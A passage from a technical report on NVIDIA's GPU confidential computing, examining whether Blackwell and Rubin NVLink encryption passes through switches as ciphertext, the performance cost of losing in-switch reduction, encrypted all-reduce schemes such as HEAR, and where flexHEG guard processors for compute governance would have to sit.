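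According to a reply in the same forum thread, Blackwell's NVLink hardware has circuits that encrypt and decrypt traffic at or near the link's full speed. This explains how NVIDIA could encrypt so much of it, but the circuits could serve either hop-by-hop or end-to-end encryption.

Verma and Drean write that NVSwitch is inside the trust boundary on Hopper but outside it on Blackwell, where it therefore cannot operate on plaintext. If they are right, Blackwell's encryption must be end to end, since a switch that decrypts traffic has to be inside the boundary.

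Their statement is the most direct public evidence on the question, but they do not explain how they know it. They compared the speed of eight-GPU Blackwell and Hopper machines with confidential computing on and off, but these tests could not show what the switch reads. They have practical experience from running a commercial service on the hardware, but they note that parts of NVIDIA's design are hidden in closed firmware.

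### Who controls a Blackwell switch

NVIDIA's setup instructions support Verma and Drean's account. For multi-GPU Blackwell systems, Nertney installs Fabric Manager on the host. The host also loads ib_umad, which Nertney describes as the software module used to control the switches. Targon's guide for operators of Blackwell machines gives the same instructions.

The switches stay out of the guest. In Nertney's example of an eight-GPU B200 server, a search for NVIDIA devices finds eight GPUs and no switches, and the launch command passes only those eight GPUs to the guest. The guide labels switches that enter a confidential virtual machine "Hopper only".

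The customer thus controls the switches on Hopper, while the host's administrator normally controls them on Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur say confidential computing aims to stop the host from reading or altering the customer's data. On Blackwell, NVIDIA can achieve this only if NVLink's protection holds even when a hostile administrator configures the switches. Nertney mentions that operators can also run Fabric Manager in a maintenance virtual machine or in the guest. NVIDIA probably wouldn't leave this choice to operators if the secrecy of the data depended on it.

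NVIDIA's account of Blackwell attestation gives a further clue about whether the switch decrypts traffic. It describes a bundle of evidence containing the GPU's hardware report and measurements from the CPU, but does not mention a report from the switch. If the switch did decrypt traffic, a customer who checked only this bundle would have no direct evidence about a chip that could read everything the GPUs exchange.

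Hop-by-hop encryption is compatible with all of these documents. A GPU itself could authenticate the switch and refuse to use the link if the switch's certificate or firmware was wrong. The customer's check of the GPU would then cover the switch indirectly. Signed firmware could also let an administrator control a switch's forwarding tables without giving access to its buffers. But NVIDIA's documents alone make end-to-end encryption the more likely design, and Verma and Drean's statement makes it considerably more likely.

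The loss of multicast under Blackwell's encryption is weaker evidence than it seems that the switch handles only ciphertext. Verma and Drean attribute the loss to the switch's position, but the R580 notes list the driver's multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode too, where the switch handles plaintext.

### What NVIDIA has left undocumented

NVIDIA has confirmed that Blackwell encrypts NVLink among up to eight GPUs. Its white paper does not say which devices hold the NVLink keys or how they get them. The driver in the guest already has a secure session with every GPU and could distribute the keys through these sessions, or the GPUs could agree on keys among themselves. In a governed system, distributing the keys through the driver could give the developer a way to copy them.

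The cipher Blackwell uses for NVLink is also uncertain, though AES-GCM is a reasonable guess. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPU uses 256-bit AES-GCM "across all its ingress and egress paths", but that sentence comes from a discussion of attacks on PCIe. It also cannot be true of every mode, since they describe Hopper's NVLink traffic as unencrypted in the same white paper.

It matters just as much whether NVLink packets carry an authentication tag, which UALink leaves optional. The white paper lists alteration by the host and replay of old messages among the threats confidential computing should stop. If NVIDIA applied those aims to NVLink, the packets need both tags and counters, or an equivalent.

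NVIDIA would also need a way to replace the keys. For 4,096-byte packets, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium's limits for AES-GCM range from 0.55 to 98 terabytes per key. A Blackwell link carries 50 GB/s in each direction, so at full load it would reach these limits in 11 seconds to 33 minutes. If one key covered all 18 links between two GPUs, it would reach them 18 times sooner. Long training runs would require frequent key replacement unless NVIDIA accepted a weaker security margin.

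NVIDIA's published information about replacing keys covers only the connection between CPU and GPU, and the documents differ. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the software replaces keys automatically. According to the R580 notes from the same month, neither Protected PCIe nor Blackwell's single-GPU mode supports key rotation. To get new keys in Protected PCIe mode, a customer has to shut down and relaunch the virtual machine.

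Outsiders could test whether the switch decrypts traffic by recording one message on both sides of it. If the encrypted payload is the same on both cables, the switch forwarded it without decrypting it. If the payloads differ, the switch removed and replaced at least one layer of encryption, although a second layer could still run from GPU to GPU. The test would require the scarce equipment that the forum reply mentions.

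Patents are unlikely to give a firm answer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, finds more technical detail in the company's patents than in its white papers, but the patent claims are abstract and cover many possible implementations. A patent on a switch that decrypts traffic would show that NVIDIA had considered the idea, not that a product uses it. The paper also notes that most of the relevant components are closed, either built into the GPU or distributed only as compiled programs.

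### Grace-Blackwell racks

The eight-GPU boards can encrypt NVLink, but NVIDIA's documentation does not show that the Grace-Blackwell NVL72 can, although both use Blackwell GPUs and NVLink switches.

Nertney and Mandakolathur state that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The rack's Grace CPUs are NVIDIA's own Arm processors and have neither. Nertney's April 2026 guide covers only machines with AMD or Intel CPUs, and NVIDIA lists only AMD and Intel platforms for confidential containers, a related way of packaging protected workloads. The GPU table in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* includes the eight-GPU B200 and B300 boards but not the NVL72.

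NVIDIA's marketing for Rubin, its next generation, also suggests that the Grace-Blackwell rack lacks rack-scale confidential computing. NVIDIA's description of Rubin, republished by the technology reseller WWT, says the platform has the first rack-scale trusted execution environment, the isolated area in which a confidential workload runs. VentureBeat similarly describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

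Encrypted NVLink is therefore probably not supported on Grace-Blackwell racks. The rack's GPUs may well have the same encryption hardware as those on the eight-GPU boards, but NVIDIA may not have provided the firmware, drivers and CPU support needed to use it. NVIDIA's current overview leaves a little doubt about the lack of support, because it states that the company's confidential computing extends to NVIDIA CPUs without specifying which ones. That statement would be true even if it covered only Vera, the CPU in the Rubin rack.

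The Grace-Blackwell rack does offer partitioning, which divides the GPUs in an NVLink domain into separate groups. The release notes for NVIDIA's 580 driver describe a default mode for racks with several tenants, in which a GPU must be reset when it moves between partitions. They also introduce a "Trusted NVLink Partition Mode". The description of this mode concerns the movement of GPUs between partitions and does not mention encryption.

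Partitions control where messages can go, but only if the devices that enforce them work correctly. A switch that failed to enforce a partition could copy plaintext to the wrong GPU. Until NVIDIA documents an encrypted mode for Grace-Blackwell racks, designers of a guard scheme should assume that the switches can read all NVLink traffic.

### Vera Rubin racks

NVIDIA's product page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company presented at CES in January 2026, describes a single security domain spanning 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs and the interconnects. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus and the entire NVLink fabric. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* also describes encryption across the high-speed interconnects. The accounts agree that the rack encrypts NVLink, but all appear to rest on NVIDIA's announcements, so they count as one source.

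None of these descriptions specifies which devices decrypt the traffic. A rack could encrypt its entire NVLink fabric by using hop-by-hop encryption on every cable. The phrase about a security domain could mean either that the switches are trusted members of the domain or that the domain's traffic is safe while it crosses them.

If Blackwell encrypts end to end, NVIDIA already has most of what it needs to do the same in Rubin. But a switch cannot add up the gradients passing through it unless it can decrypt them, so NVIDIA has a reason to let Rubin's switches decrypt at least some messages. NVIDIA could also have combined end-to-end and hop-by-hop encryption, as UALink 2.0 does.

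A list of attested devices also would not show whether Rubin's switches can read the traffic. NVIDIA says that attestation covers the Vera Rubin platform, but its product page does not list the devices. Hopper's attested switches handle plaintext, but a verifier might also attest a switch that holds no keys, for example to check that it runs approved firmware and keeps partitions apart.

A newer way of deploying these systems makes it harder to work out who controls the switches. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October, which lets AI developers run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers owned by someone else, without a virtual machine in between. According to NVIDIA, the tenant controls the host and its whole software stack. The trust boundary includes the tenant's administrators but not the infrastructure's owner.

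On an eight-GPU server, whoever controls the host could also control Fabric Manager, and through it the switches. In an NVL72, the switch trays are separate computers with their own operating system, so a tenant could control all 18 compute trays without administering the switch trays. If the infrastructure owner kept administering the switch trays, a party that NVIDIA does not trust with the data would control the switches, which would favour end-to-end encryption. If the tenant took over their administration, it would be easier to justify letting the switches decrypt data.

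Confidential Bare Metal protects a developer's model from the owner of the building by giving the developer more control over the machine. Trusting the developer this way is awkward for governance, because the developer may be the party under scrutiny.

### The evidence by system

| System | NVLink encryption | Switch and trust boundary | Devices attested | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
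| Eight-GPU Hopper, Protected PCIe | None | Inside, handles plaintext | CPU, GPUs and switches | Strong: NVIDIA documents the mode in detail |
| Eight-GPU Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Probably outside, forwards ciphertext | CPU and GPUs, with no switch listed | Strong for encryption. Moderate for the switch: Verma and Drean state its position, and NVIDIA's setup instructions fit |
| Grace-Blackwell NVL72 | Probably not supported | Inside, if the traffic is plaintext | No confidential mode documented | Moderate and indirect: required CPUs, platform lists and the "first rack-scale" claim for Rubin |
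| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Unknown | Not itemised | Moderate for encryption, which rests on NVIDIA's announcements. No direct evidence on whether the switch decrypts |

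## Multicast and arithmetic inside the switch

Besides forwarding packets, an NVLink switch can copy one packet to several GPUs (multicast), or add up numbers from many GPUs and return only the total (in-switch reduction, which NVIDIA calls NVLink SHARP). The switch can copy encrypted data without decrypting it if the receivers share a key. With ordinary encryption, however, it has to decrypt the numbers before adding them, so in-switch reduction is the main reason a designer might let a switch decrypt.

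### All-reduce around a ring

Suppose eight GPUs have each computed a gradient of size S and all of them need the total. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU divides its gradient into eight parts and sends data only to the next GPU in a circle. GPU 1 sends its first part to GPU 2, which adds its own first part and passes the sum to GPU 3, and so on. Meanwhile, the other GPUs do the same with the other parts. After seven steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one part. The GPUs then take seven more steps to pass the finished parts around the circle.

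By the end, each GPU has sent 14 parts of size S/8, or 1.75 S. For N GPUs the formula is:

data sent per GPU = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With 72 GPUs, this comes to 1.97 S.

A ring works well with end-to-end encryption because the switch only forwards packets. Each GPU decrypts what its neighbour sends, adds its own numbers and encrypts the result for the next GPU. However, the GPUs must use some of their computing capacity for the additions, and a 72-GPU ring needs 142 consecutive steps. Communication libraries can also arrange the GPUs as a tree, which needs fewer consecutive steps.

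### All-reduce in the switch

The third-generation NVSwitch chip, used in Hopper systems, has circuits for arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, they can add integers and several kinds of floating-point number, find minimums and maximums, and serve up to 128 groups of GPUs in parallel. Each chip can perform 400 billion 32-bit floating-point operations per second. Its 64 ports can receive 1.6 TB/s, or 400 billion 32-bit numbers per second, so the chip can add numbers about as fast as they arrive.

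NVIDIA counts 2N + 2 read and write operations at each GPU for an all-reduce of this kind. That count fits a sequence in which each GPU handles one of the N parts and requests that part's sum from the switch. The switch reads the part from all N GPUs, adds the copies and returns a single sum. The GPU then writes the sum back to the switch once, and the switch copies it to all N GPUs.

Over the whole operation, each GPU sends N parts for the switch to add and one finished part for it to copy. It receives one finished sum and N copies. Each part has size S/N, so:

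data sent per GPU = (N + 1)/N × S

With in-switch reduction, each GPU sends 1.125 S in an eight-GPU server and 1.014 S in a 72-GPU rack, where S is the size of the data each GPU contributes to the all-reduce. This is 36% and 49% less, respectively, than each GPU sends in a ring. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB/s, so if bandwidth were the only limit, an all-reduce of 10 GB across 72 GPUs would take about 22 milliseconds in a ring and 11 in the switch.

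Verma and Drean note that in-switch reduction helps most when developers split each layer across GPUs, because an all-reduce then follows each of the layer's two main blocks. It helps little with mixture-of-experts traffic, which doesn't need to be summed.

### Why a switch cannot add ciphertext

AES-GCM encrypts with exclusive-or, which does not carry between bits as ordinary addition does, so the sum of two ciphertexts does not determine the sum of their plaintexts.

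Suppose AES produces the secret number 5 for GPU A and 9 for GPU B. If the GPUs encrypt the values 3 and 1, the ciphertexts are 3 ⊕ 5 = 6 and 1 ⊕ 9 = 8, and a switch that adds them gets 14. If both GPUs encrypt 0, the ciphertexts are 5 and 9, and the switch again gets 14. The correct totals are 4 and 0, but the receiver could not tell which was right, even if it had both secret numbers.

Floating-point numbers are even harder to add when encrypted, because a processor must first compare their exponents and line up their digits, and encryption scrambles the exponents. The switch also lacks the key needed to compute an authentication tag for the new total. In *HEAR* (2023), Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler therefore treat end-to-end encryption and ordinary in-network arithmetic as incompatible, and propose a different kind of encryption for all-reduce.

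An NVIDIA table comparing its Hopper-generation NVLink network with conventional networks shows a similar division, with encryption in the GPU and collective arithmetic in the switch. This is weak evidence that NVLink encryption is end-to-end, since hop-by-hop encryption would need encryption circuits in the switch too. But the table does not rule out such circuits, and it describes an earlier generation than the one that first encrypted NVLink.

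### Copying ciphertext

Unlike arithmetic, multicast does not require the switch to change the data. GPU A could encrypt a packet once and address it to a group, and the switch would send a copy to every member. The authentication tag would cover the group's address, and each receiver would check that it belonged to the group and had not already accepted that packet.

All the receivers would need the same key, so multicast works with one key per sender or one for the whole group. With a separate key for each pair of GPUs, the sender would have to encrypt the data 71 times to reach the rest of the rack, and the switch's ability to copy data would not help.

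Encrypting NVLink therefore did not require NVIDIA to turn off multicast. NVIDIA may have turned it off because Blackwell uses pair keys. Verma and Drean describe multicast and in-switch arithmetic as parts of the same feature, so NVIDIA may also have found it simpler to disable both.

Encrypted multicast would recover little of the lost all-reduce speed. If the GPUs do the additions and the switch only copies the finished parts, each GPU sends S, which is less than with in-switch reduction. But each GPU still receives as much data as in a ring, and because NVLink carries data in both directions at once, the busier direction limits the speed.

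| All-reduce method | Sent per GPU, N = 8 | Received, N = 8 | Sent per GPU, N = 72 | Received, N = 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, switch only forwards | 1.75 S | 1.75 S | 1.97 S | 1.97 S |
| GPUs add, switch copies | 1.00 S | 1.75 S | 1.00 S | 1.97 S |
| Switch adds and copies | 1.125 S | 1.125 S | 1.014 S | 1.014 S |

Encrypted multicast would be more useful when one GPU has data that all the others need, such as a new set of parameters. The GPU could send the data once instead of 71 times.

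### Multicast on Hopper

Verma and Drean say confidential computing slows Blackwell more than Hopper partly because Blackwell loses multicast. Hopper's switch can work on plaintext, but NVIDIA also ruled out the driver's six multicast functions in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, at least as of August 2025.

Both accounts can be right, because Verma and Drean describe what a Hopper switch can do with readable data, while NVIDIA describes what software is allowed to make it do. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the company's own NCCL is the only communication library allowed in this mode. The notes don't mention whether NCCL can still use in-switch reduction internally. If NCCL sets up the reduction through the same six functions, it can't use in-switch reduction in Hopper's protected mode either. Verma and Drean also tested a newer driver, so NVIDIA may have added support later.

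Measuring how much of the speed difference comes from multicast would require an all-reduce test on both generations. Verma and Drean found another cause that could explain much of it. On Blackwell, the overhead of starting work on a GPU doubles when a confidential virtual machine has several GPUs instead of one, but on Hopper it hardly changes.

### What confidential computing costs

Most of the measured slowdown arises between the CPU and the GPU, where the CPU has to send its commands and data through a slow encrypted channel. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran large matrix multiplications on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed with confidential computing on, but lost 13–27% of throughput when serving language models. Verma and Drean found that starting one operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4.

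Software can avoid much of this overhead with a CUDA graph, which records a long sequence of commands and replays it with a single command. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, imitated the work of generating one token. The step took 2.41 times as long with confidential computing on as with it off when the CPU sent each command separately, but only 1.04 times as long with a CUDA graph. A slowdown in a complete application is therefore weak evidence about NVLink unless the testers have accounted for the CPU overhead.

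Two groups tested the connection between GPUs directly. In June 2026 Verma and Drean published results for a server with eight B300 GPUs and one with eight Hopper-generation H200s. The tests on both servers ran in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX, with the same driver version. They compared each server's performance with confidential computing on and off.

| Effect of confidential computing | 8 × B300, NVLink encrypted | 8 × H200, NVLink in plaintext |
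|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth kept in large transfers | 89% | 94% |
| Time added to each exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |

The H200 serves as a control because its links carry plaintext. Small exchanges slow down on it by almost as much as on the B300, so encryption on the wire cannot be the main cause of the delay. Verma and Drean attribute the delay to work that the GPU's firmware does before each operation between GPUs, but the firmware is closed and they could not confirm this. Encryption may explain more of the lost bandwidth than of the delay. The B300 lost five percentage points more bandwidth than the H200, but the two GPUs differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate of encryption's share.

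Asad and Grunseid got similar results on four B200s. Transfers by the GPU's dedicated copying hardware lost 11–12% of their bandwidth, and those by its general-purpose processors lost 18%. A short write to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7, an increase within Verma and Drean's range.

They blame NVLink encryption for these losses, but they had no system with unencrypted NVLink to compare. They also found that the GPUs were busier when confidential computing was on, and concluded that the GPUs were spending the time encrypting. That conclusion is doubtful, because dedicated circuits probably do the encryption on Blackwell, and a GPU usually counts as busy while a communication routine waits for data. Verma and Drean's explanation of the delay is more convincing.

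Asad and Grunseid's all-reduce test is also poor evidence of the value of in-switch arithmetic, because the unprotected test probably did not use it. They report a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other, but their bandwidth figures work out to losses of 16% for all-reduce and 13% for all-to-all. With four GPUs, switching from in-switch reduction to a ring would raise the traffic from 1.25 S to 1.5 S. Together with an 11% loss from confidential computing, that should have cut all-reduce speed by about 26%. The observed loss is much closer to that of all-to-all, which cannot use in-switch arithmetic.

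A delay of 10–15 microseconds matters when GPUs exchange small messages often. A model with 80 layers and two all-reduces per layer would need 160 exchanges to generate a token. If each incurred the full delay, the token would take 1.6–2.4 milliseconds longer to generate. The delay matters much less in training, where GPUs exchange large gradients less often.

#### Complete workloads

The results for complete workloads vary widely, mostly because of differences in software.

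| Workload | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7 on eight B200s, adapted software | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, adapted software | 1–7.5% | NVIDIA |
| Serving Kimi K2.6 on eight B300s, standard software | 30–57% | Verma and Drean |
| Training two models of about 40 billion parameters on eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 21% | Verma and Drean |
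| Fine-tuning a small add-on to Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s | 30% | Verma and Drean |

The way developers divide a model among GPUs also affects the performance loss. Processing one request at a time, Kimi K2.6 kept 59% of its normal throughput when Verma and Drean split each layer across four GPUs, but only 46% across eight. Asad and Grunseid found that when two GPUs shared each attention layer, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. With a different model whose attention layers were not shared, the loss fell from 11% to 2%. Developers can thus reduce the loss by choosing a layout with fewer all-reduces.

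The low losses in the table probably exclude the effect of losing in-switch arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid explain that their serving software used its own all-reduce method both with and without confidential computing. If that method never used in-switch arithmetic, the comparison could not measure how much performance is lost without it.

NVIDIA's baseline is harder to interpret. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B with SGLang, a program for serving language models, and measured an average throughput loss of about 4% across 14 settings. The model takes up about 397 GB at one byte per parameter, so it must have run on at least two GPUs, but NVIDIA does not specify how many. NVIDIA ran the baseline without SGLang's option for symmetric memory, which gives every GPU a matching buffer that the others can access directly.

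Leaving out that option does not prove that the baseline avoided multicast. Asad and Grunseid mention a routine in FlashInfer, a library that SGLang uses, which needs multicast and takes a different path when confidential computing blocks multicast. NVIDIA tested modified versions of both programs, and Verma and Drean link the SGLang change to replacing that multicast requirement. If NVIDIA also used the modified versions in the baseline, the routine may have avoided multicast in both runs. NVIDIA's result therefore shows that confidential computing can add little overhead with this software, but not how much performance is lost by giving up in-switch arithmetic.

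A much larger figure comes from gentic.news' *Blackwell NVLink Breaks Confidential Compute, 61% Regression Reported*, a machine-written article about the same model. It attributes the number to a GitHub ticket by the user verdacloud but gives no link, hardware configuration, software version or baseline, so the 61% figure is not usable evidence. Even if it is accurate, it could include the CPU overhead of unadapted software.

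No published test isolates the effect of losing in-switch reduction under encryption, and all of these measurements come from systems with at most eight GPUs. In-switch reduction saves 36% of traffic with eight GPUs and 49% with 72, so the effect of losing it could be larger in a rack.

### Letting the switch decrypt

Petrie and Aarne propose making any switch that does arithmetic a flexHEG node. The switch would decrypt the GPUs' data, add the numbers, and encrypt the total before sending it on. It would also have to check each input's authentication tag before adding, because one forged input would corrupt the total for every GPU.

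This keeps the speed of in-switch reduction if the encryption circuits can keep up with the ports. But the GPUs would have to trust the switch to add correctly as well as to keep the data secret. No GPU computes the total, so none can attach an authentication tag to it. A receiver can verify that the total came from the switch, but it would need the original inputs to check the arithmetic.

Petrie and Aarne's key scheme would also expose more data than the arithmetic requires. Each sender uses one key for all its recipients, so a switch given that key to add gradients could also read everything else the sender transmits through it. To prevent this, each GPU would need a second key, used only for data that the switch has to add. UALink 2.0 makes a similar distinction.

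Even with separate keys, the switch would decrypt sensitive data. In training, it would add gradients, which carry information about the model and the training examples. In a model whose layers are split across GPUs, it would add intermediate results computed from users' prompts. Limiting decryption to all-reduce traffic protects messages between pairs of GPUs, but an attacker who compromised the switch could still learn a lot about the work.

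The GPUs would also need evidence that the switch was running approved firmware. Yin and Wang report that on current B300 systems, a customer's attestation evidence does not cover the switches' routing tables or the program that manages them. A scheme with decrypting switches would need evidence that covers both, and the switches would need physical protection comparable to that of the GPUs.

### Adding numbers that stay encrypted

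Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. General-purpose schemes run far too slowly for a network switch or make the data much larger. Chrapek and colleagues designed HEAR, a simpler scheme that supports only the operations common in all-reduce.

For integers, HEAR replaces exclusive-or with addition that wraps around at a fixed limit. Each participant adds its own secret pseudorandom number to its value and subtracts its neighbour's. When the switch adds all the ciphertexts, every secret number except the first cancels out.

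Take three GPUs with the values 3, 5 and 2 and the secret numbers 7, 12 and 4, in arithmetic that wraps around at 16:

GPU 1: 3 + 7 − 12 = −2, which wraps to 14

GPU 2: 5 + 12 − 4 = 13

GPU 3: 2 + 4 = 6

The switch adds 14, 13 and 6 to get 33, which wraps to 1. A GPU that knows the first secret number, 7, subtracts it and gets −6, which wraps to 10, the correct total. The switch never holds a key, and the devices generate new secret numbers for every all-reduce. For integers, the ciphertext is no larger than the data.

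Chrapek and colleagues tested HEAR on Piz Daint, a supercomputer with a 100 Gb/s network, using CPUs instead of GPUs. With 16 MiB messages, HEAR reached about 80% of the normal all-reduce throughput. For 16-byte messages, encryption added 7.1% to the communication time. In simulations of neural network training, each step took 31% longer for an image model whose only communication was all-reduce, and 3–17.5% longer for three other models. These figures measure the slowdown from adding encryption to an existing all-reduce, but not the time a switch would save by doing the additions.

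NVLink would be much more demanding. One CPU core could encrypt 9 GB/s with HEAR, so keeping up with the 900 GB/s that a Blackwell GPU can send would take about 100 cores. The GPU or dedicated circuits would have to do the encryption instead.

Floating-point numbers, the usual format for gradients exchanged between GPUs, are a bigger obstacle. HEAR hides them by multiplying them by a secret factor, which must be the same for all participants or the sum would be meaningless. The switch would need modified arithmetic circuits to add the encrypted values, and the results would lose some precision. The protection is also weaker than for integers, because two GPUs with the same value in the same position produce the same ciphertext.

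Developers could avoid new circuits by converting gradients to integers with an agreed scale, since NVIDIA lists integer addition among the switch's functions. This might work on existing switches if their adders wrap around as HEAR requires. But the total of 72 numbers can need seven more bits than each number alone. If the GPUs convert 16-bit gradients to 32-bit integers to make room for the total, each GPU sends 2.03 times the size of the original gradient, slightly more than the 1.97 times it would send in an encrypted ring. Adding in the switch therefore reduces the data sent only if the GPUs would have exchanged 32-bit numbers anyway, or if they can reduce each number in the gradient to nine bits so that the total fits in 16 bits.

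HEAR also leaves the total open to tampering. A hostile switch could add 100 to it without knowing any secret number, and the GPUs would decrypt a total that was 100 too high. Chrapek and colleagues describe authentication tags that a switch can sum along with the data, but estimate that the tags could increase the data's size by more than 200%. Each GPU in a 72-GPU rack would then send over three times the size of its gradient, much more than in a ring. Chrapek and colleagues know of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

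*DPAR* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases a secure all-reduce on differential privacy, which limits what an observer can learn about any one input, usually by adding random noise. Noise that remains in the total can make training less accurate, so an evaluation of this approach would have to measure the trained model's quality as well as speed.

### Leaving the arithmetic to the GPUs

The remaining option is to keep end-to-end encryption and do every all-reduce on the GPUs, as protected Blackwell servers already do. The slowdown depends on the share of working time spent on all-reduce. Suppose in-switch all-reduces take up 10% of a training step, bandwidth limits their speed, and the GPUs cannot do other work in the meantime. Replacing them with ring all-reduces on the GPUs would then lengthen the step by about 5.6% with eight GPUs and 9.5% with 72. The slowdown would be smaller if the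 GPUs could compute during these all-reduces.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% from a guard system in typical circumstances, 5% if regulators required it, and 20% if it had high-level support. By this standard, a 9.5% slowdown would be too much for ordinary regulation but acceptable under an agreement that governments strongly supported. All-reduce often matters less when serving mixture-of-experts models, so giving up in-switch arithmetic there could cause a slowdown small enough to be acceptable under ordinary regulation.

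## Where guard processors must sit

End-to-end encryption hides traffic from a compromised switch, but also from a guard processor between the GPUs. A designer who wants to keep the switch outside the trust boundary and still inspect the traffic has to either put guards at the ends of the connection or give guards between the GPUs the decryption keys.

Guards also have to cover every way out of the GPU. According to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the proposal, nobody should be able to bypass the check without making the chip permanently inoperable, even by sophisticated physical tampering. A GPU in an NVL72 can send data over NVLink, over a direct link to its CPU and through network cards. NVIDIA's current figures for Rubin show that a guard has to be faster the closer it sits to the GPU's arithmetic:

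| Connection | Bandwidth per Rubin GPU |
|---|---|
| GPU memory | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink | 3 TB/s |
| Link to the CPU | 0.9 TB/s (two GPUs share 1.8) |
| Network cards | 0.45 TB/s |

### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne's cluster-formation protocol puts guard processors at the ends of a connection. For example, GPU A and GPU B might each have a guard processor, with a switch between them that only forwards packets.

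1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which. The list treats each direction separately, so it has two entries, A → B and B → A.
2. Each guard reads the list to find its recipients. Guard A finds GPU B, and guard B finds GPU A. The switch does not appear on the list.
3. Each guard looks up its recipient's public key in a local table or requests it from an outside authority. The authority can refuse, or can approve the connection with a limit on time or bandwidth.
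4. Guard A generates a random session key, K_A, and loads it into the circuit that encrypts GPU A's outgoing data. Guard B does the same with its own key, K_B.
5. Guard A encrypts K_A with GPU B's public key and sends it through the switch, which cannot decrypt it. Guard B sends K_B the other way.
6. Each guard decrypts the session key it receives. It can also check that the authority approved the sender.
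7. Guard B loads K_A into the circuit that decrypts GPU B's incoming data, and guard A loads K_B into the matching circuit for GPU A.

The GPUs can now exchange data:

GPU A → switch → GPU B: GCM(K_A, N; header; data)

GPU B → switch → GPU A: GCM(K_B, N; header; data)

The guards do not have to process these packets, because the encryption circuits do that work.

The protocol has a weakness when GPU A has a second approved recipient, GPU C, because Guard A sends both recipients the same key, K_A. An attacker who extracts the key from GPU C can read what GPU A sends to GPU B, and can send GPU B a forged packet with GPU A's identifier and a valid tag. Petrie and Aarne suggest signatures as a partial remedy, but these would expose the forgery only after GPU B had used the data. Lost packets also complicate the signatures, because both guards have to compute the digest over the same traffic.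 A separate key for each pair of GPUs would remove the weakness but rule out encrypted multicast.

If every GPU in an NVL72 sends to every other, the guards have to deliver 72 × 71 = 5,112 encrypted keys at the start. To avoid repeating this whenever a key reaches its packet limit, they could run the public-key exchange once and derive later keys from the first ones.

The protocol depends on the encryption circuits accepting keys only from the guard. If software on the GPU can load another key or turn encryption off, two GPUs can communicate without appearing on the list. NVIDIA has not documented such a restriction for NVLink on any system.

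### The cost of encrypting NVLink

Petrie and Aarne get their figure of 75 operations per byte by counting 14 rounds of AES with about four operations each, which they round to 50, and adding half as much again for the authentication tag. Since a GPU encrypts what it sends and decrypts what it receives, the bandwidth in both directions counts. For newer GPUs the estimate becomes:

| GPU | NVLink, both directions | Operations per second | Share of the GPU's 8-bit arithmetic |
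|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.9 TB/s | 68 trillion | 3.4% |
| Blackwell | 1.8 TB/s | 135 trillion | about 2.7% |
| Rubin, current specification | 3 TB/s | 225 trillion | 1.3% |
| Rubin, as first announced | 3.6 TB/s | 270 trillion | 1.5% |

The Blackwell percentage relies on a speed inferred from Rubin's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* gives Rubin's 4-bit training speed as 35 quadrillion operations per second, 3.5 times Blackwell's. Blackwell would then perform 10 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, and about half as many 8-bit operations.

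The share falls from one generation to the next because arithmetic has grown faster than NVLink. But these percentages understate how hard it is to encrypt in software, because most of a GPU's arithmetic comes from circuits that multiply matrices, which are of little use for AES. Rubin's general-purpose units perform 130 trillion 32-bit floating-point operations per second, fewer than the 225 trillion operations the encryption needs. Software could process several bytes in one operation, but encryption would still take up a large part of those units' capacity.

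Dedicated circuits are much more practical. A circuit that finishes one 16-byte AES block per clock cycle at 1.5 GHz, a plausible speed, handles 24 GB/s. A Blackwell GPU would need 75 of them for NVLink. A Rubin GPU would need 125, or 150 at the 3.6 TB/s NVIDIA first announced.

An 800 Gb/s network card would need only eight or nine. Such a card carries 100 GB/s in each direction, while a Blackwell GPU's NVLink connections carry 900 GB/s. Petrie and Aarne point out that encryption circuits are already common in 800 Gb/s network cards, so an NVLink guard that did its own encryption would need nine times the throughput of hardware already on the market.

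Petrie and Aarne also describe a check that needs less computation, for guards that cannot keep up with the traffic. The two guards share a secret random schedule, and the sender computes a genuine authentication tag for only about one block in N. The other blocks carry dummy tags, and an attacker cannot tell which tags are genuine. With N = 9, circuits as fast as those in an 800 Gb/s card could handle Blackwell's NVLink traffic. If the receiver checked every genuine tag, an attacker who altered one block would have an 89% chance of going undetected, and one who altered 100 blocks would have a chance of about 1 in 130,000. In their proposal, the receiver checks only some of the genuine tags, which makes detection slower.

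This method detects altered data but does not hide it. An undeclared GPU could still read the traffic, so random checks cannot enforce a limit on cluster size.

### On the GPU die or in its package

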